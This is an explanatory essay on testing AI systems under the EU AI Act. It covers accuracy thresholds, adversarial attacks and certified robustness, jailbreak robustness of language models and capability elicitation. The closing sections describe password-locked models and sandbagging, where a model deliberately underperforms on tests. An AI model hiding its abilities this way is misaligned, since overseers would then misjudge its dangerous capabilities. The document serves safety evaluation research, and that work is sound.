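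Developers try to keep test data representative through stratified sampling, which gives every subset of the data the same proportions of, for example, men and women or healthy and diseased skin. This is difficult with several characteristics at once, because two sexes, five age bands and four skin types make 40 groups, and the firm's 50 melanomas would come to about one per group. A developer might instead balance each characteristic separately, but then an average could hide poor results for, say, older women with dark skin. Keeping all of a patient's photographs in either the training or the test data gives a better idea of how the software will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the images. A confidence interval reflects the size of the sample, and it can mislead if the sample leaves out some groups of patients.

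Finally, the developer has to decide what score is good enough. If the software is compared with doctors, the developer has to choose between the average dermatologist and the best one. The threshold also depends on what the software is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software replacing a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients would have to outperform dermatologists, while software that supplements visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate. If the software does something nobody did before, there is no existing performance to compare it with, so the developer has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable. The developer also has to say whether every group of patients must reach the threshold, and whether the whole confidence interval must lie above it.

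Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard to regulate how providers make and document these choices but to leave the acceptable level to providers, and ultimately to the authorities. European standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions, and there is little scientific agreement on acceptable error rates across so many uses. Existing international standards follow the same pattern. Under one on software testing, for example, developers are expected to justify their metrics by the risks involved, but the standard does not prescribe the metrics. More specific standards may help with method. Portail Qualité lists a draft, prEN 18281, on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, which would be relevant to skin images. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that such standards will set a limit on missed melanomas.

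### A self-certified emotion-recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) went through most of these choices with a working system. They assessed software that reads emotions from faces, a use that the Act classes as high-risk. The software came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer and a film's plot changes with the viewer's expression.

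The team took its criteria from the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire covering six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team ran out of time and assessed only reliability and fairness, although its preliminary analysis had found medium risk in other dimensions as well.

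Nobody maintained the original software any more, so the team rebuilt it so they could change it. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 53.88% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For each face, the model divides 100% among the four emotions, and the largest share is its confidence. The average confidence was about 27%, barely above the 25% of an even split. The entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, was 1.38, almost the maximum for four options (ln 4, or about 1.39). The team could not see this from the accuracy figure alone and had to look at the probabilities. They also could not assess fairness, because the training images had no information on age, sex or race.

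They enlarged the model from about 1,700 adjustable parameters to over 300,000, added a third set of images, and labelled the images by demographic group. The new version was 68.19% accurate on the test images, above the minimum of 60%. Accuracy was 69.78% for female faces and 66.22% for male faces. It was nearly 70% for faces labelled Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American, and the team considered this gap of 7.85 percentage points acceptable. But accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people.

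The team concluded that the system satisfied the catalogue on both dimensions. They left the problem with older faces unsolved because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would need fixing before certification for other uses. This may be reasonable for an art installation, but it shows how much a pass depends on the stated purpose, since a provider selling the same model to care homes should fail with the same test results.

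The figures are also less reassuring than the pass suggests. The team compared the old model's validation result with the new model's test result on a different mix of images, so some of the 14-point improvement may come from the change of images. They counted the rise in average confidence, from 27% to 78.7%, as a gain in reliability. But if that average covers the same images as the 68.19% accuracy, the new model's confidence is about ten points too high, whereas the old model's was far too low. Either model would mislead a user who relied on its confidence to decide when to trust it. Accuracy here means agreement with the images' emotion labels, which may differ from what the people in them felt. The skin-image firm has a more reliable standard for comparison, because a laboratory can examine a suspicious mole.

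### Why the pass had no legal effect

Autischer and colleagues state that their exercise was not a conformity assessment under the Act. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the Act was final. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. The legal procedure, which ends with an EU declaration of conformity, also requires a plan for monitoring the system after release. The provider would first have to check that the use is legal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

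A company selling this software would also have to go to a notified body rather than certify it itself, because the Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics and there is no accuracy standard to apply. Autischer and colleagues built the improved system, tested it and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that an outside assessor would have provided additional validation.

They still found the catalogue valuable as a development tool. Its questions led them to examine the model's confidence and to collect the demographic data, and both revealed weaknesses that a single accuracy figure had hidden.

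### Limits fixed before the test

Medical testing offers a stricter model, with limits planned from the start. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) without a clinician interpreting the images. Before the device's pivotal trial, the investigators set minimum values for sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the device correctly clears. Both minimums are needed because a device that declared every patient healthy would have perfect specificity but zero sensitivity, and one that sent every patient to a specialist would have the reverse.

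Manufacturers of stents, pacemakers and other high-risk medical devices follow a similar rule when they validate software for detecting defective items. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) describe the calculation in *Navigating the EU AI Act*. The manufacturer chooses a reliability and a confidence level according to the risk. Reliability is the detection rate that the software has to reach, and confidence is how sure the manufacturer wants to be that it does. If the test allows no missed defects, the sample size is calculated in the same way as for a clean series of trials, with a missed defect in place of a dangerous success. High-risk inspections typically use 95% confidence and 99% reliability, which again requires 299 trials, each on a defective item. If the manufacturer follows recommended practice and uses a sample in which a quarter to a half of the items are defective, the software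 has to inspect roughly 600 to 1,200 items in total.

Under this rule, software with a true detection rate of 99.5% would fail more than three times in four, because it would miss at least one defect in 299. A manufacturer can choose a plan that tolerates a few misses, but it then needs a larger sample. It can't run the test, find two misses and then decide that two are acceptable.

Zanon Diaz and colleagues recommend further safeguards for software based on machine learning. The developer should lock away the final test images and never use them to design or train the model. Before the formal validation, the software should run on the production line for two or three months with its outputs hidden while people continue the inspections, so that the manufacturer can compare its results with theirs. They propose this procedure but do not report results from using it. They also note that real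 defects in this industry are rare and difficult to imitate, a problem no formula can fix. A manufacturer may have to use artificial defects, and a perfect score on those is weak evidence that the software will detect real defects that look different.

A limit set beforehand is still a judgement. Someone chose 99%, and Zanon Diaz and colleagues note that the AI Act sets no such number. But the result cannot influence a choice made before testing. Autischer and colleagues, by contrast, gave their reasons for accepting low accuracy for older people in the same paper that reported the 45.61%. If they had set a minimum for every age group in advance, the system would have either passed or failed.

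### Is "accurate enough" a value judgement?

One objection to the whole approach is that "accurate enough" is a value judgement presented as a measurement. The strongest evidence for this is the comparison of the cautious and sparing programs, since which one is better depends on how bad one thinks a missed melanoma is. The objection is also a legal one, because EU product law expects its basic requirements to be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance even without standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider this much harder for accuracy than for requirements on lifts or machinery. Two providers could choose very different levels of accuracy and call both appropriate, and an authority would have no official number to cite against either.

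The objection is right about the threshold, but the measurement is not a matter of opinion. People who disagree about the value of U can still agree that the cautious program missed 5 of the 50 melanomas and raised 45 false alarms. With those counts, anyone can apply their own weights and work out which program is better. An authority can also ask the provider to justify its threshold and can compare the software with the dermatologists it is meant to replace. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to make the value judgements deliberately and write them down. They don't want the law to prescribe uniform thresholds, which they think could not work for such varied uses.

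This defence works only if the provider discloses enough. Someone who sees only an F1 score of 0.64 cannot tell the cautious program from the sparing one. Outside auditors and enforcement agencies may also lack the access or staff to reconstruct what the developer did. The provider, who profits from the sale, also makes the first judgement about how much harm to other people is acceptable. Writing that judgement down gives others something specific to challenge, though it does not make the judgement fair. For example, Autischer and colleagues published the figure for people aged 70 and over, so a gallery with many older visitors could cite it as grounds for rejecting the system.

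## Why robustness is harder to prove than accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness as well as accuracy. The skin-image firm could test some kinds of robustness the same way it tests accuracy, for example by photographing the same moles again in poor light and reporting the percentage of correct answers. But the article also covers people who alter an input on purpose, and for this the firm has to show that no altered photograph exists that would fool the software.

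Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's outputs. The provider's measures must address, "where appropriate", adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Machine-learning researchers usually call both kinds of resilience robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with the research. Article 15 does not require that no adversarial example exist, but a provider who claims a system is resilient still has to say what it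 is resilient against and how the provider knows.

### A claim about every input in a range

Researchers usually state a robustness claim for one input at a time. If the software labels a photograph x correctly, it is robust at x when it gives the same label to every image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. The distance may be the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). A single mislabelled image within that distance refutes the claim.

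*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls robustness of this kind a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. A robustness claim is therefore a claim of absence, although robustness appears beside accuracy in the Act. It has one advantage over the claim that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon, because ε sets an exact limit on the size of the input changes it covers.

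That limit is part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a robustness claim is either impossible to test or trivially false. Someone who could swap the photograph for another patient's would change the output of any program. Carlini and colleagues also recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

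Even a narrow range contains far too many images to check. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A common limit in this research lets an attacker move each value up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Each value then has up to 17 settings, and the number of possible images can have about 185,000 digits.

### Ordinary variation and deliberate attack

Ordinary variation is easier to deal with. The firm can collect photographs from new phones and badly lit rooms and count the errors. The usual confidence interval applies as long as the sample resembles what clinics will send. The test can miss a very rare failure, but that may be acceptable if failures occur at random.

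An attacker searches for changes that increase the model's error rather than choosing them at random. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from the original photograph and uses the model's gradients to calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error. It moves all the pixels slightly in those directions, returns any that have left the permitted range to its edge, and repeats this for perhaps hundreds of steps. The resulting image can look identical to the original. The average error over random changes is a poor guide to the error an attacker can cause, because the attacker needs only the worst image in the range.

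If a capable attacker searches a range and finds no failure, Carlini and colleagues regard that as strong evidence that none will occur there by chance either.

Some providers can reasonably leave attackers out of their robustness claims. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) sets out a safety argument for a track detector in which the developers may argue that adversarial attacks are irrelevant to its use, provided a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain approves. The developers still have to show robustness under the adverse conditions specified for its operation. A patient has little reason to fool the skin software, but someone sending photographs to support an insurance claim might have one.

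### What a failed attack shows

When attackers matter, the obvious way to test a system is to attack it. If an attack fools the software on 30% of the photographs, the software is robust on at most 70% of them, and a better attack could lower that figure. Testing by attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, but a provider needs a lower bound to show compliance.

How testers combine their results can make the bound worse. Goodfellow (2018) complains in *New CleverHans Feature* that many papers report only the most successful of several attacks. Suppose ten attacks each fool the software on a different tenth of the photographs. The highest error rate from any single attack is 10%, yet an attacker who can try all ten succeeds on every photograph. Goodfellow recommends taking the worst result for each photograph before averaging, though the corrected figure still covers only the attacks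 that testers ran.

Defences for image classifiers can seem robust only because nobody has tried the right attack. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient (the direction information that attacks follow) useless but did not remove the adversarial examples. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker that each defence's own paper had set.

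Developers responded by testing their defences against attacks designed for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had undergone such tests, and found every one weaker than its developers had claimed. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image altered which values were kept, so the output changed abruptly and the gradient at any one point did not predict the output nearby. Its developers had run attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

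That version included adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers. In the 2018 tests, a model with adversarial training alone had kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, so the extra defence had made the model less robust. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools. But no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and they conclude that nobody can automate such testing.

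This is awkward for conformity assessment, which relies on checks that different assessors can repeat. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates Article 15 into checks such as whether the system has been stress-tested, and whether the provider monitors incoming data for changes and carries out red teaming, meaning deliberate attacks by testers. An assessor can answer all of these from the records. Most of the thirteen defences would also have passed a check for adversarial testing, since their developers had done some.

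An assessor could also ask how strong the attack was. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a copy of the defence that is as close to the original as possible but has an adversarial example planted in it. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure against the original is little evidence that the original is robust. This is the same idea as the positive control for elicitation. An attack that finds the planted example could still miss a different weakness, so passing this test does not prove that the defence is robust.

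### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Certification proves mathematically that no failure exists within a certain range, instead of searching for one. Some methods trace every permitted change through the network, layer by layer, which takes too much computation for large models. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this by building a new classifier around the original without examining the original's internals.

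The new classifier makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original classifier labels every noisy copy, and the label with the most votes becomes the answer. A small deliberate change to the input cannot shift this vote by much, because the distribution of noisy copies largely overlaps with the one for the unaltered input.

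Cohen and colleagues calculate exactly how far the vote can shift. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. All the other labels together have probability 1 − p, so the runner-up cannot have more than that. The winner then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

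The formula comes from the worst case among classifiers that give the winning label 99% of the time around x, which is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d towards that boundary lowers the winning label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The share is still 91% after a move of 0.5, but it falls to 63% after 1.0 and 50% after 1.16, where another label could win. Any real classifier with the same 99% does at least as well, however the attacker finds the change.

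Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is wrong. For a bound of 0.99, about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes have to go to that class. If the votes are too divided, the procedure abstains. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 1.9 at this noise level, because a finite sample can't bring the lower bound up to 1, just as a clean series of trials can't bring an upper bound down to zero.

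In tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifier with σ at 0.5 was right on 57% of the images, and for 37% it was both right and certified to a radius of 1.0. Doubling the noise allowed a radius of 3.0, but for only 12% of the images. It also lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%, because noise that hides an attacker's change also hides some of the picture. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

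The 37% figure combines a guarantee about individual images with an average across images. For each certified image, the guarantee covers every change within the radius. The share of images certified was measured on 500 test images, with a 95% interval of roughly four percentage points either way.

### What the certificate leaves out

A radius of 1.16 is small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it covers changing one value from black to white, or 100 values by about 30 of 255 steps each. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, the change is about three quarters of a step per value. Moving every value by 8 steps, the limit used in many attack tests, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12, ten times the certified radius.

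Other changes fall outside the range. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees alters nearly every pixel, so the ℓ2 distance is large even though a doctor would hardly notice the change. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) gives rotation as an example of a change such certificates are unlikely to cover.

Cullen and colleagues' main criticism is that a certificate guarantees a constant answer, but not a correct one. If a program always answered "harmless", every vote would be unanimous and every photograph, including those of melanomas, would get the largest possible radius. Cohen and colleagues can exclude such errors from their 37% because they know the right answers for their test images, but a clinic using the software does not. If someone altered a photograph before it reached the clinic, smoothing might certify the wrong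 label with no sign of the attack. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them which alterations won't change the answer.

In response to the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none, they accept that certification can improve security but expect users who hear "guaranteed" to neglect other precautions. They offer no direct evidence for this prediction, and it does not affect the mathematics. A provider could avoid the problem by stating, next to the word "certified", the radius, the kind of change and the share of images covered.

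Certification was not routinely used by 2026. Cullen and colleagues describe the research as still at low technical readiness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. It also reports that no existing defence satisfactorily combines scale, proof and practical robustness for deployed models that handle both images and text. Adversarial training still holds up under attack, but it scales poorly, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over from one kind of attack to another.

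### The range the AI Act does not name

Both kinds of evidence depend on someone choosing the range. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, November 2025) argues that the Act leaves this choice open and that the planned standards do too little to help. The one international document on robustness that European standards bodies had adopted, a technical report on neural networks, defines robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet that definition if it were taken literally. The skin software, for example, cannot work when a thumb covers the lens.

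Tamponi and colleagues distinguish "robustness of what", meaning which measure of performance has to stay stable and how stable, from "robustness to what", meaning which disturbances the system has to withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The paper compares two studies of similar networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, the researchers ran six adversarial attacks at three strengths each. In the tuberculosis study, they trained the network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured how far the same accuracy statistic fell, but neither result establishes the kind of robustness tested in the other study, because a network that copes with American X-rays could still fail when a few pixels are altered.

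One proposed remedy is to write standards in layers. General standards would define the terms and principles, while standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances, link them to stages of development and point to suitable tests. The European standards bodies would also run a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks. Providers could add proposals and report their experience, so the guidance could change between revisions of the standards. The Commission's request supports part of this, because it calls for at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to a system's purpose.

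The proposal would make robustness claims easier to compare and stop providers from testing only against disturbances that suit them. It is still an outline, with no finished list of disturbances for any domain and no threshold for any test. Tamponi and colleagues want the lists to be exhaustive but concede that identifying every risk is unrealistic, so a system could pass every listed test and still fail on an unlisted disturbance. Work on the separate European draft on robustness began only in August 2026, and providers still have to define the range of disturbances themselves.

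### Why the method does not extend to general-purpose models

The range of input changes that a proof must cover is harder to define for language models. Smoothing adds a little noise to numbers, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that text consists of separate units from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be changed by small fractions. Researchers have tried masking random words instead. *CluCERT* (2025) describes such applications to text as limited and says earlier methods need a lot of computation because each certificate requires running the model many times. It offers a more efficient way to certify language models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends certification to models that take pictures and text together and reports certified robustness against some recent attacks, but it covers only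 changes to the picture.

The main difficulty would remain even with faster methods. A text certificate of this kind guarantees only that the model's behaviour stays the same if someone changes a few words of a given prompt, and a person who wants dangerous help can write a different prompt. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the limit made sense for pictures. The attacker has to stay close to the original photograph, because replacing a cat with a dog also changes the right answer. With language models, a harmful answer is wrong whatever the prompt was, so the attacker can use any prompt.

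Failure is also hard to define. A mislabelled mole is plainly an error, but Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to judge whether a model's instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers often use another language model to judge, but it also makes mistakes. Attackers may also retrain the model. Image research never allowed this, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can simply make it inaccurate. Rando and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, see little hope of principled defences under these conditions. They add that even the problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

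The law partly reflects this. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists the duties relevant to robustness, including adversarial testing of general-purpose models for systemic risks under Article 55. A developer can fulfil a duty to test without proving that no attack exists. The same gap between testing and proof affects any safeguard that must withstand determined misuse.

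To prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer would need a precisely bounded set of inputs, a clear definition of failure, and a method that covers the whole set. The image researchers had the first two. People buy a general-purpose model because they can ask it anything, so its developer cannot bound the inputs without changing the product. Limiting the outputs to a fixed set, like the skin software's two labels, would change it just as much.

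## Capability tests and the abilities they miss

Nobody can check every request that users might send to a general-purpose model, so developers usually rule out a capability indirectly. They choose a proxy task, an easier or safer task that anyone causing the harm would also have to be able to do, and test the model on it. If the model fails even with the best help the testers can give, they conclude that it cannot do the dangerous task either. Similarly, a coach can conclude that a runner who gives up after five kilometres could not finish a marathon, but only if she was well, had decent shoes and was making an effort.

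### From a dangerous act to a test task

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, divides a capability test into four steps. The tester decides what harm to measure, such as the number of hidden security flaws a model adds to a company's code each month. She then builds a proxy task, gets the best performance she can from the model on it, and uses the result to estimate the most harm the model could do in real use. The developer's argument assumes that the proxy is fair, and experiments cannot fully settle whether it is. They can give much better evidence on whether the testers got the model's best performance.

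The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 specified how hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities. Anthropic had to assume that attackers might get around the model's refusals or steal the model, so it had to test a version without the safety training that makes the model refuse. Otherwise, testers could mistake refusal for inability. The company also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as software tools, expert prompting and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Testers also had to check that the results reflected the model's abilities and not faults in the test.

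### The 2–8 hour checkpoint

One threshold in this policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Testing for that directly would mean giving a model the whole job for an extended period. Anthropic decided it could rule the threshold out if a model failed an earlier checkpoint, the ability to complete, without help, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The researcher's job includes a lot of programming, so a model that can't do these tasks can hardly replace the researcher.

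Anthropic had already applied the checkpoint to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. According to the model's system card, a published report of tests, Anthropic gave it 42 real software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. The model solved 23% of them on average, well below the 50% needed to reach the checkpoint. In another test, it had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. It reached the required score in 4 of 30 trials (13%), below the 20% limit. That result is weaker evidence than the first, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would do this badly about one time in four.

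The 23% also depends on how Anthropic counted repeated attempts. It had earlier planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it reasoned that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it averaged over single attempts, which gives a lower score unless the model solves exactly the same tasks every time.

Still, the argument is good for a model this far below the limit. Many of the 42 problems were probably easier than the tasks in the checkpoint, since they only had to take more than an hour, and a model that fails most of the easier ones will probably fail the harder ones too. The argument doesn't work in reverse. Anthropic states that success on its tests is not necessarily direct evidence that a model could greatly speed up AI research. The tests supply a well-defined problem and an automatic score,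 while a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth solving.

### After the model passes

Once a model passes a proxy task, the developer can no longer cite failure on that task as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Anthropic had begun to face this problem with its quick biology tests by the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model scored so high on one public set of biology questions that Anthropic stopped treating the set as a valid way to rule anything out. On a longer biology task, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out the dangerous capability and one above 80% would indicate it. The model scored 69.7%, so the result was inconclusive.

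The software tests followed the same pattern. RE-Bench is a set of seven research-engineering tasks created by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. Anthropic ran four of the seven on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the score of the solution supplied at the start and 1 is the score of a human expert's solution. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which tabulates passes and failures from METR's later runs, lists success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for its successor, Opus 4.6. Success rates and scaled scores are not comparable, but with Opus 4.6 passing 97% of the time, nobody can cite failure on the test as evidence that it lacks the capability.

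The developer then needs a harder proxy or some other kind of evidence. Harder proxies are slow to produce, because someone has to write tasks that take an expert a day or more and establish how long they take. METR (2026) expanded its main collection of software tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours more than doubled, but only to 31.

Other evidence also has weaknesses. Anthropic's argument about automated research for Opus 4.6 drew partly on a survey. METR reviewed the argument and doubted the survey because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. The same objection applies to the checkpoint, because a test designed to rule out full replacement of a researcher would not detect whether a model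 could make ten researchers much faster.

### Meta's cyber tests with and without tools

A model may fail a capability test because the testers didn't draw out an ability it has. The elicitation gap is the difference between the result they got and the best result the model could have produced. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best possible result, but if a second team gets a better result from the same model, the gap was at least as large as the improvement.

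The best-documented case involves *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a collection of security tests for language models. Meta published the tests in April 2024, including some on finding and exploiting software faults. The models did badly, and *CyberSecEval 2* concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their state at the time. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 0.05 out of 1 on one set of tests.

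Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, thought the method made the tests unrealistically difficult. A model had to answer in a fixed format without first writing out any reasoning or trying anything. They reran the tests and let the models reason at length, use the kind of tools a human researcher would have, see the results and correct their mistakes. The table shows average scores on the set where GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05.

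| Model | Meta's paper | Original method, best of 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, best of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not tested | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 Turbo reached a perfect score within ten attempts when it was given tools. Repeated attempts without tools achieved much less. Glazunov and Brand expected the original method's score to level off at around half of full marks, however many attempts they allowed, because every solution it produced was only partly right.

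The weaker models' results are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools, but it may not have lacked the ability. Gemini 1.5 Flash also scored low until Glazunov and Brand added a sentence to the prompt explaining what the test required, and its score then rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected a similar improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Better elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if the test is faulty. On a second set of problems, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with tools and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the problems had a much easier, unintended solution. With that solution removed, the score was 0.55.

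Meta's conclusion about the practical danger may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand thought models had to improve substantially before they could make a real difference to a security researcher's daily work, much of which consists of finding the right place to look in a large system. But the score of 0.05 was not evidence for Meta's conclusion, because the same model could get full marks.

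### The RE-Bench gap

Anthropic's RE-Bench results show a similar discrepancy. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.21 on the four tasks Anthropic used. METR had earlier tested the same model on the same tasks and got about 0.51. That difference of 0.30 is ten times the 0.03 improvement Anthropic measured between that model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic states that its scores are not directly comparable with METR's because of infrastructure differences, which it aimed to reduce. Some of the gap may also come from how each team counted repeated attempts. Google DeepMind's score for one of its models on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. The 0.30 gap therefore does not measure elicitation alone. It also does not overturn the finding on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because 0.51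 is still well below a human expert's score and Anthropic also relied on other tests. However, the gap does make the small step from 0.21 to 0.24 weak evidence of how close either model was to the threshold.

Readers often have no way to check for such a gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that tested language models. Only about a fifth of the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, stated whether reasoning was turned on. The typical paper also tested a model that was 10.5 points behind the best one available at the time on an index of general capability. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. Many papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it, and the lag was only 3.5 points among the papers that gave one. They did not rerun any tests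 and cannot say how many findings would change. But about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and a developer who cited one as evidence of inability could be relying on a test of an old model with reasoning turned off.

### Recovering a skill hidden behind a password

In these cases, nobody knew the model's full ability beforehand. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024) created models whose full ability they did know. They trained each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They used the score with the password as the measure of full ability, then tried to reach it by fine-tuning the model without using the password.

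The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. When answers were long, such as complete programs, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a program. Fine-tuning on one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

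Redwood Research offers a plausible explanation for why so few examples are enough. The model already has the skill, so training only has to remove a simple rule about when to perform badly, much as a few examples can remove a model's habit of refusing.

Fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked model on a weaker model's answers, it outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own full ability, and adding more examples did not close the gap. They note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, for which the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. When the task was to explain errors in code, the locked model stayed far below its full ability even with good examples.

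They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the correct ones. This requires a way to recognise correct answers, but no examples to learn from. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors, but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution that training could strengthen. When the locked model produced only random text, the method failed completely. Whether reinforcement learning works matters most for a model that is better than any available human at a task, because nobody could write good examples for it.

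The models in these experiments were tiny by 2026 standards. Greenblatt and colleagues list reasons why real hidden abilities might be harder to recover. A password is a very simple condition, and the special training they used to create the hidden skills may have made those skills easy to recover. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The method also tests only for skills that some prompt could reveal, not for what a model could do with new tools or extensive retraining.

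A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a team of testers could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from ordinary ones. Further training was the most dependable way to recover the hidden performance, but it also improved some of the ordinary models, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

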